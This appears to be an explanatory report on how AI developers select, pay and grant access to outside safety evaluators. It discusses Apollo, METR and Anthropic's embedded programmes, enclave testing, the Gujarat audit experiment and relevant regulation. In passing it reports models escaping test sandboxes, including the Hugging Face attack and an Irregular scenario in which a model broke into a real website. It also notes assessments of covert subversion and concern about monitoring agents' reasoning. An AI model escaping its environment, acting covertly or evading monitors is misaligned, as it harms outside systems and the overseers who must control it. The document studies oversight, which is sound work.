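An embedded assessor is an outside tester who works on the developer's premises or in its systems for a set period. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the field, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

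Apollo will send six people to work within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the agreed task, which is to assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give the models a reason to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
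4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

These claims are well chosen because any of them could turn out to be false. But the wording also limits Apollo, since a serious problem unrelated to subversion would be outside its task.

METR's first assessment looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within the limits of that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

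According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training to check whether a model behaves as intended. Goodfire, which specialises in working out what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a hospital wanting an independent opinion would learn less from it than from Apollo's reports.

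Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

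Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or gets a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI against rumours and half-remembered conversations. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a failed test that nobody wrote down, asking OpenAI to confirm it may reveal who talked. If OpenAI then refuses, the public will learn that Apollo heard something but not what it heard.

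Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. So Apollo's answer to a dispute over redactions or staff statements is to make the dispute public. Apollo would have a stronger answer if a neutral person could read the full report and decide whether a redaction was necessary.

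Agreements like these could also address conflicts of interest. An assessor that might sell itself to the developer, or whose staff might want jobs there, has a reason to please it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, which Mowshowitz takes as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. An agreement could require assessors to disclose acquisition talks and to observe a cooling-off period before joining the developer. A similar period before joining a rival would address developers' worry about trade secrets. ITPro's account of the four agreements mentions none of these measures.

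### Was this "employee-like access"?

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal staff messaging service. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

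The missing messages may matter more than the list of approved staff. An assessor has to know roughly what to ask in an interview, but a search of old messages can reveal a problem she hadn't thought of. Messages also show what people said before they knew an assessor would read them. But they contain gossip, personal matters and plans for products unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably give access only to certain channels or dates.

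OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI is right that no standard exists, but that doesn't explain why it offered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo has said that a truly independent assessment needs the same access as an employee has, including to records that the developer would rather not show. Apollo accepted less and called the pilot a first step. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let in credible assessors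 when nobody was forcing it to, but he thinks the programme plainly falls short of the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's promise.

### Three researchers who lost their jobs

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shortly before the announcement probably made employees more cautious about speaking frankly to outside assessors. The company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

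Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports him saying that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets, and he denied leaking any. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

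OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

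Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't shown its evidence and the researchers can't prove what its managers were thinking. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone could break a rule on sensitive information while doing his job of talking to METR. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR, but METR was among the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November.

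The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. If Korbak's account of his dismissal is accurate, a colleague who wants to talk to an assessor safely can't tell what Korbak did wrong. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. Apollo's terms do make the rules clearer, since an employee now knows whether she is on the approved list. But if she isn't and wants to report something awkward, she also knows that Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation goes very far.

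### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its own embedded programme a month before OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September, and on 15 October the company said that six METR staff had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms, which are in several ways looser than Apollo's at OpenAI.

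| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | six | six |
| Subject | four agreed claims about subversion | the company's risks, incidents and practices |
| Contact with staff | approved employees; OpenAI must know about others | employees may share information as with a colleague who works on alignment risk |
| Off limits | what OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
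| Redactions | confidential information, including evidence | narrow categories fixed in advance |
| What assessors may say about redactions | how they affect the conclusions | whether they were justified |

Anthropic can't veto publication, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The advance list of redaction categories is probably the most useful term for readers, because a developer that has to fit each redaction into a category agreed months earlier will find it harder to justify removing something embarrassing.

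METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had this level of access when it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

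Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks. The comparison helps explain the team's daily work, but METR is there on terms that Anthropic wrote, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic shows how much a developer can remove from a report without changing its conclusion. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it. METR received data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

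METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and thought the use of AI probably explained most of the increase. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

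The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the embedded programme. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. In a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers would have lost little by taking METR's word if the evidence had been clear, but other specialists might have interpreted these figures differently if they had been able to see them.

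METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. The researchers in the summer pilot at OpenAI couldn't give readers that information.

In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The concern about helping other companies go faster is serious, and it would apply to almost any honest report on this subject. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, so it had other reasons to care about what the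 report contained.

The public still learned something from METR's access. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who had seen only the public version could not have made that criticism. METR could make it without revealing any redacted figures, which may be the best an outside tester can do under such terms.

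### A test in which both sides kept their secrets

Testers sometimes have secrets too, because a developer who kept their questions could train its next model to answer them well. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet normally sends her questions to the developer's computers. She could run the test on her own machines if the developer gave her the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but anyone who has the weights can copy the model. In August 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, reported on a test that avoided both problems. MINT Research describes how the test worked.

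The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The hardware also signs a record of which code is running, which is called attestation. Google and AVERI first agreed on the code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave encrypted. The questions came from an unused reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark. The enclave ran only after both sides had approved, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

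Agreeing on the code was the hard part, because Google's code for running the model contained trade secrets, and an evaluator's code for grading answers may contain them too. If AVERI approved code it couldn't read, that code might copy AVERI's questions and send them out. The designers therefore divided each program into very small pieces and let each side hide the sensitive ones. A hidden piece could use only operations from a permitted list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI would then know that the code couldn't send out its questions, even without knowing everything the code did.

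The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting everything that runs Gemini into pieces of this kind was too much work, so AVERI accepted some Google code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. The test also ran on Google's cloud, where Google's services sign and check the attestation record. A suspicious evaluator would want someone other than Google to do that. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing time, by the report's estimate, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of human effort.

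This method works best for a fixed list of questions. An adversarial tester adapts to each answer, so the enclave would have to return answers throughout the test. She might also want to change her tools halfway through, and each change to the code could require another round of approval. The method doesn't help an evaluator who needs to read training records or talk to engineers.

The hospital could write 500 handovers in the style of its own wards, including old brand names, and test the assistant on them in the enclave without the software company seeing them. The company couldn't prepare the assistant for those cases, so the hospital could use them again after the next update. The hospital would have to check that the version in the enclave was the one it was going to buy.

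The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on who receives the results. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for the model was made public.

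## Who chooses and pays outside testers, and what rules require

The software company usually hires and pays the outside firm that tests its product. If the firm finds that the hospital assistant shows nurses the wrong patient's record, it has to tell a client who would rather not hear it and who will decide next year whether to hire the firm again.

### What a severe report can cost the tester

Suppose the firm tests the assistant once a year and makes a profit of P each time. After a mild report, the company renews the contract with probability r. After a severe one, it renews with a lower probability, s. If every later report is mild, a renewed contract is worth P / (1 − r) on average, counting the renewals that follow it. A severe report therefore costs the firm

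(r − s) × P / (1 − r)

With invented figures of $50,000 for P, 90% for r and 50% for s, the cost is $200,000, or four years' profit. It rises as the relationship becomes more secure, reaching $450,000 if r is 95%.

Keeping quiet is risky too, since a thief or another tester may find flaw B later, and people will ask why the firm missed it. If the chance of this is one in five, the damage to the firm would have to exceed $1 million before silence cost more, on average, than the severe report. A well-known firm with many clients could lose that much, but a small firm that depends on one contract doesn't have that much to lose. The company can promise that this year's fee won't depend on the result, but the firm will still worry about next year's.

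The company can also get a mild report without pressuring anyone. Firms differ in how hard they look and in what they call serious, so the company can pick one known for leniency, or hire several and show the hospital only the report it likes best. If three firms each independently have a 70% chance of finding flaw B, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The hospital could therefore receive a report that doesn't mention flaw B even if all three firms worked honestly. The hospital should ask how many firms tested the assistant and insist on seeing every report.

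### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the people who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the effects of taking that power away from half of a group of factories.

The state's High Court had set up the audit system in 1996. Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly report by an auditor who visited three times to take measurements. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

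The experiment began in 2009, lasted two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
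3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the business.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

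Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. For one pollutant, fine particles in the air, the researchers counted how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who invents a reading will probably choose one in this range, because it is within the limit but not suspiciously low.

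| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%.

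Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, reported pollution was still higher under the new system. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution was also modestly lower under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the study, Gujarat's regulator had punished offenders by cutting off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

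Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody checked his readings, and checks alone would do little if lenient auditors still won more business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for measurements. Some cheating continued under the new system, as the 39% in the table shows, and about 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year.

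The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, but they cite a study that found signs of the same problem in credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

### Could somebody assign testers to AI companies?

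The software company chooses and pays its testers, much as the plants did, so the same temptation exists. A regulator or an association of hospitals could collect a fee from every developer, keep a list of approved testing firms and assign one to each product. The fee would have to be high enough to pay for a real search.

The first difficulty is that there are few testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all licensed to do the same standard job. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. They also do different things, so a random draw could assign a group of biologists to check who has access to patient records. The regulator could draw within each specialty, but some specialties would have only one or two organisations. Developers would also object to showing an unreleased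 model to a randomly chosen firm, especially if it had just worked for a rival.

Checking the testers is even harder. A college could repeat a reading at the same chimney and expect roughly the same number, but two red teams choose different attacks. If the second team finds a flaw the first missed, the first may have been lazy, unlucky or dishonest.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, proposed by the economist Rahman, in which an inspector's employer changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. In the hospital example, the assigning body could plant five known flaws in the test copy of the assistant. If a careful tester has a 60% chance of finding each one, her chance of missing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A firm that reported none of them almost certainly didn't search properly. The assigning body would have to hide the list from the software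 company, which might pass it to the testing firm, and keep the planted flaws from ever reaching a ward. It would also learn only how well the firm finds flaws like the planted ones.

An honest report also needs someone with the power to act on it. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut off their electricity. No one has comparable power over most AI products, but a hospital can refuse to buy the assistant, and a software company with few customers would take that seriously.

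### Fees, donations, free use and public money

METR takes no payment for assessing the risks of advanced AI, and most of its money comes from donations. Its supporters include several foundations, the UK government's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

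METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free use is less tempting than cash because staff can't spend it, but it saves money that METR would otherwise have to raise, and a developer can stop it at any time. METR acknowledged in a report quoted by NPR that free use and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

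Donors could pay for evaluators to use released models if developers stopped providing them for free. But they can't buy access to an unreleased model, which only the developer can grant, so even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators.

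Donations can also influence what gets tested. METR's mission is to find out whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, and its donors presumably share that concern. Funding that work is a good use of their money, but it doesn't pay for checking how well an assistant summarizes a hospital handover. A hospital association or a patients' charity might pay for that.

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees or on donors. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two new security flaws. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another weakness in an attack that worked about half the time. An evaluator who was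 rushed or eager to please could easily have stopped at the first conclusion.

But CAISI and its British counterpart worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so the company still decided whether they could test its systems. Governments also have reasons to withhold results. Political pressure reportedly kept the US government from publishing the study in which researchers found 139 ways to make AI systems fail.

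Some evaluators work for several kinds of client. Apollo Research has developed tests for deception under contract to the UK institute, tested an OpenAI product before release, and advised an AI developer. Having several clients makes Apollo less dependent on any one of them, but it also means that readers of any one report need to know who else Apollo was working for at the time.

### How OpenAI chose its assessors

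The four organisations that OpenAI let into its systems in November 2026 did not apply to a neutral body. OpenAI reached an agreement with each of them, on different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer either.)

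OpenAI has good reasons to vet people who will see unreleased models. But a veto over individuals also lets a developer keep out a researcher known for harsh reports, and nobody outside would notice. An agreement could limit the veto to security grounds and require the assessor to publish how many people the developer turned down.

METR's policy implies that OpenAI isn't paying for METR's assessment. In its report on the programme, NPR doesn't say whether the other three are paid. NPR quoted a post by Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, who wrote that auditing works only if auditors get the access employees have, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

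OpenAI gives outside testers more freedom to choose their methods. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended testing, in which independent laboratories apply their own methods to a particular risk. OpenAI still decides which laboratories to invite and whether to invite them again.

### When the developer owns part of the tester

A developer can also buy its tester, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire, one of its assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had already invested in Goodfire as part of a $50 million funding round in April 2025. A stake like that could make an assessor too hard on OpenAI as easily as too soft, and it gives OpenAI another reason to worry about its secrets.

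In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose tools companies use to red-team their own AI applications. If the hospital assistant runs on an OpenAI model and the software company tests it with Promptfoo, the model's supplier would own the tool used to find the model's faults. The tool may work as well as before, perhaps better with OpenAI's money, but a hospital could no longer call the result independent of OpenAI.

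Other business ties can create the same conflict as owning shares. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. If the evaluators found something that made those tools harder to sell, it would hurt their colleagues at Accenture. The two companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict.

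Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. Banning everyone with a friend at a developer would leave very few evaluators. METR has instead adopted a policy of weighing the skills a project needs against possible bias.

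Several evaluators now publish such ties under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. In its AEF-1 disclosure, the biosecurity group SecureBio reported that OpenAI had given it four business days with the Astra model. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Such disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a report, but they don't make the evaluator less dependent on the developer.

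### One faulty test scenario at several developers

Developers tend to hire the same few testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with testers including two government institutes and three private laboratories: METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular). METR has also worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

If all these companies rely on one tester, they share its mistakes. Suppose a test environment has a 20% chance of containing a fault that hides flaw B. Two firms that built their environments independently would both miss the flaw for this reason 4% of the time. If they shared one environment, they would both miss it 20% of the time, and their matching reports would look like confirmation.

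Irregular's fault in 2026 did a different kind of damage, because it let models reach real systems outside the test. A commentary in SC Media, a computer security publication, describes what happened. OpenAI disclosed that a supposedly isolated environment was connected to the public internet. The target's invented name happened to match that of a real website, and the model broke into the site, treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems from the environments of outside testers. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

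Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures stemmed from the same problem in a single test scenario, so what looked like unrelated failures at several companies apparently had one cause. The attack on Hugging Face that summer had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment through an unknown flaw in its software.

Sharing a supplier has one advantage, because a single repair helps everybody. Irregular fixed the fault and notified the people affected. If each developer had used a different firm with a similar fault, each firm would have had to discover the fault itself.

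The SC Media commentary recommends that customers ask for three things in their contracts. The tester should keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment and whether it could reach the internet. The tester should warn every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if it discovered the fault while working for someone else. It should also be able to identify which earlier runs the fault affected. Large developers may get this information through their relationships with evaluators, but a small software company probably won't unless its contract requires it.

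If two firms have tested the assistant, a hospital should also ask whether they used the same environment before it counts their reports as two opinions.

### What the rules require

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set detailed rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms about who may attack their systems in tests. Firms that supervisors select must have testers imitate real attackers against their live systems, normally at least every three years.

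A bank may use its own staff as testers if its supervisor approves. The supervisor must check that the bank has enough people for the job and has avoided conflicts of interest. The information about likely attackers must still come from an outside provider, and every third test must use outside testers, so a bank that tests every three years could go nine years between outside tests. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers every time.

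DORA also requires testers to have proven skill and a good reputation, and to hold a certificate or follow a formal code of conduct. Outside testers must be insured too, and the bank still selects and pays them.

The EU published a code of practice for AI models in July 2025. Developers of the most powerful models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for the most serious risks, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or they looked for a suitable evaluator early on and couldn't find one. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

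The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are so scarce. The code requires evaluators to have expertise, good information security and a commitment to protect trade secrets. A firm that earned all its income from one developer could meet all three conditions.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

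| | DORA | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester | the bank, with a supervisor's approval for its own staff | the developer | the company |
| Who pays | the bank | normally the developer, unless the evaluator declines | presumably the company |
| Conditions for the tester | skill, reputation, certificate or code of conduct, no conflict of interest for internal staff | outside the company, with expertise, security and confidentiality | "independent" and "external" |
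| When it applies | at least every three years for selected firms | before release, with exceptions, for those who sign | since September 2026, voluntarily |

A California bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, in the version that the state Assembly passed in 2025. A register would help a hospital that can't tell a competent firm from an incompetent one, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

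When NPR reported on the accord, no law anywhere required AI developers to have outside evaluations, and the EU only recommended them. Kokotajlo wants laws that require them and specify how extensive they should be. Gujarat shows how such a law could fail. Audits there were already compulsory before the experiment, and auditors could lose their licences for cheating, yet more than a quarter of the readings were false. A law that requires outside testing but lets developers choose and pay their testers might produce many lenient reports.

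Lawmakers could improve on this by copying only part of the experiment. A developer could propose three qualified firms and let a regulator pick one. That would protect trade secrets better than a random draw, though the developer might propose three lenient firms. Or lawmakers could let the developer choose its tester but require it to keep that tester for five years, so that the firm wouldn't lose the contract over a severe report in the first year. In the earlier example, s would equal r until the last year, so the $200,000 penalty for honesty would apply only then.

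### Does outside testing restrain anyone?

Some campaigners for stricter AI laws think outside evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that evaluations can't restrain companies at present because nobody has to act on a bad result, yet they let a company tell the public that respected outsiders have examined its model. The campaigners also object that evaluations leave outsiders to prove a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe.

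Beth Barnes of the evaluator METR once told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she wouldn't describe the group's work up to then as meaningful oversight. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something worrying.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asks whether red teaming is a real examination of risks or mainly a set of "accountability rituals" that outsiders expect. Her example is a contest in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new weaknesses in two models that anyone could download. OpenAI decided what counted as new, but it was unclear which weaknesses it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. It also couldn't withdraw the models if somebody found a serious weakness.

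Evaluators respond that they provide evidence other people need before they can decide anything. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with developers as "informal" trials and says the world needs outside evaluators with formal arrangements and guaranteed access. The UK institute has said it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has of its models' safety.

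Defenders of evaluations add that a law requiring them will be easier to pass and enforce if competent evaluators already exist. This is plausible, but the same argument could justify any arrangement, however weak, as preparation for a better one, so it matters whether the terms are improving. METR can now publish criticism of Anthropic without permission, which it couldn't have done under its early agreements. The summer pilot at OpenAI was a step backward, because the evaluators couldn't say what the company had removed.

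The campaigners seem right that outside evaluators have rarely, if ever, stopped a release, but their claim that the evaluations achieve nothing is less convincing. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and users are better off if OpenAI knows about them. But a company could use a narrow test like this as proof that its product is safe in general. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton research blog, reports that OpenAI's Lama Ahmad raised a related problem in 2024, saying there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, and on which subjects.

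The hospital can avoid much of this by hiring the testers itself. Suppose 20 hospitals considering buying the assistant each put $5,000 into a pool. At $100 an hour, the pool would pay for 1,000 hours of testing. If each search for a deep flaw takes 60 hours and succeeds one time in five, as in the earlier bounty example, the hospitals could expect to find about three deep flaws. The software company would only have to provide a test copy. The testers would report to the hospitals, which would want to hear about a missing drug before they sign the contract.
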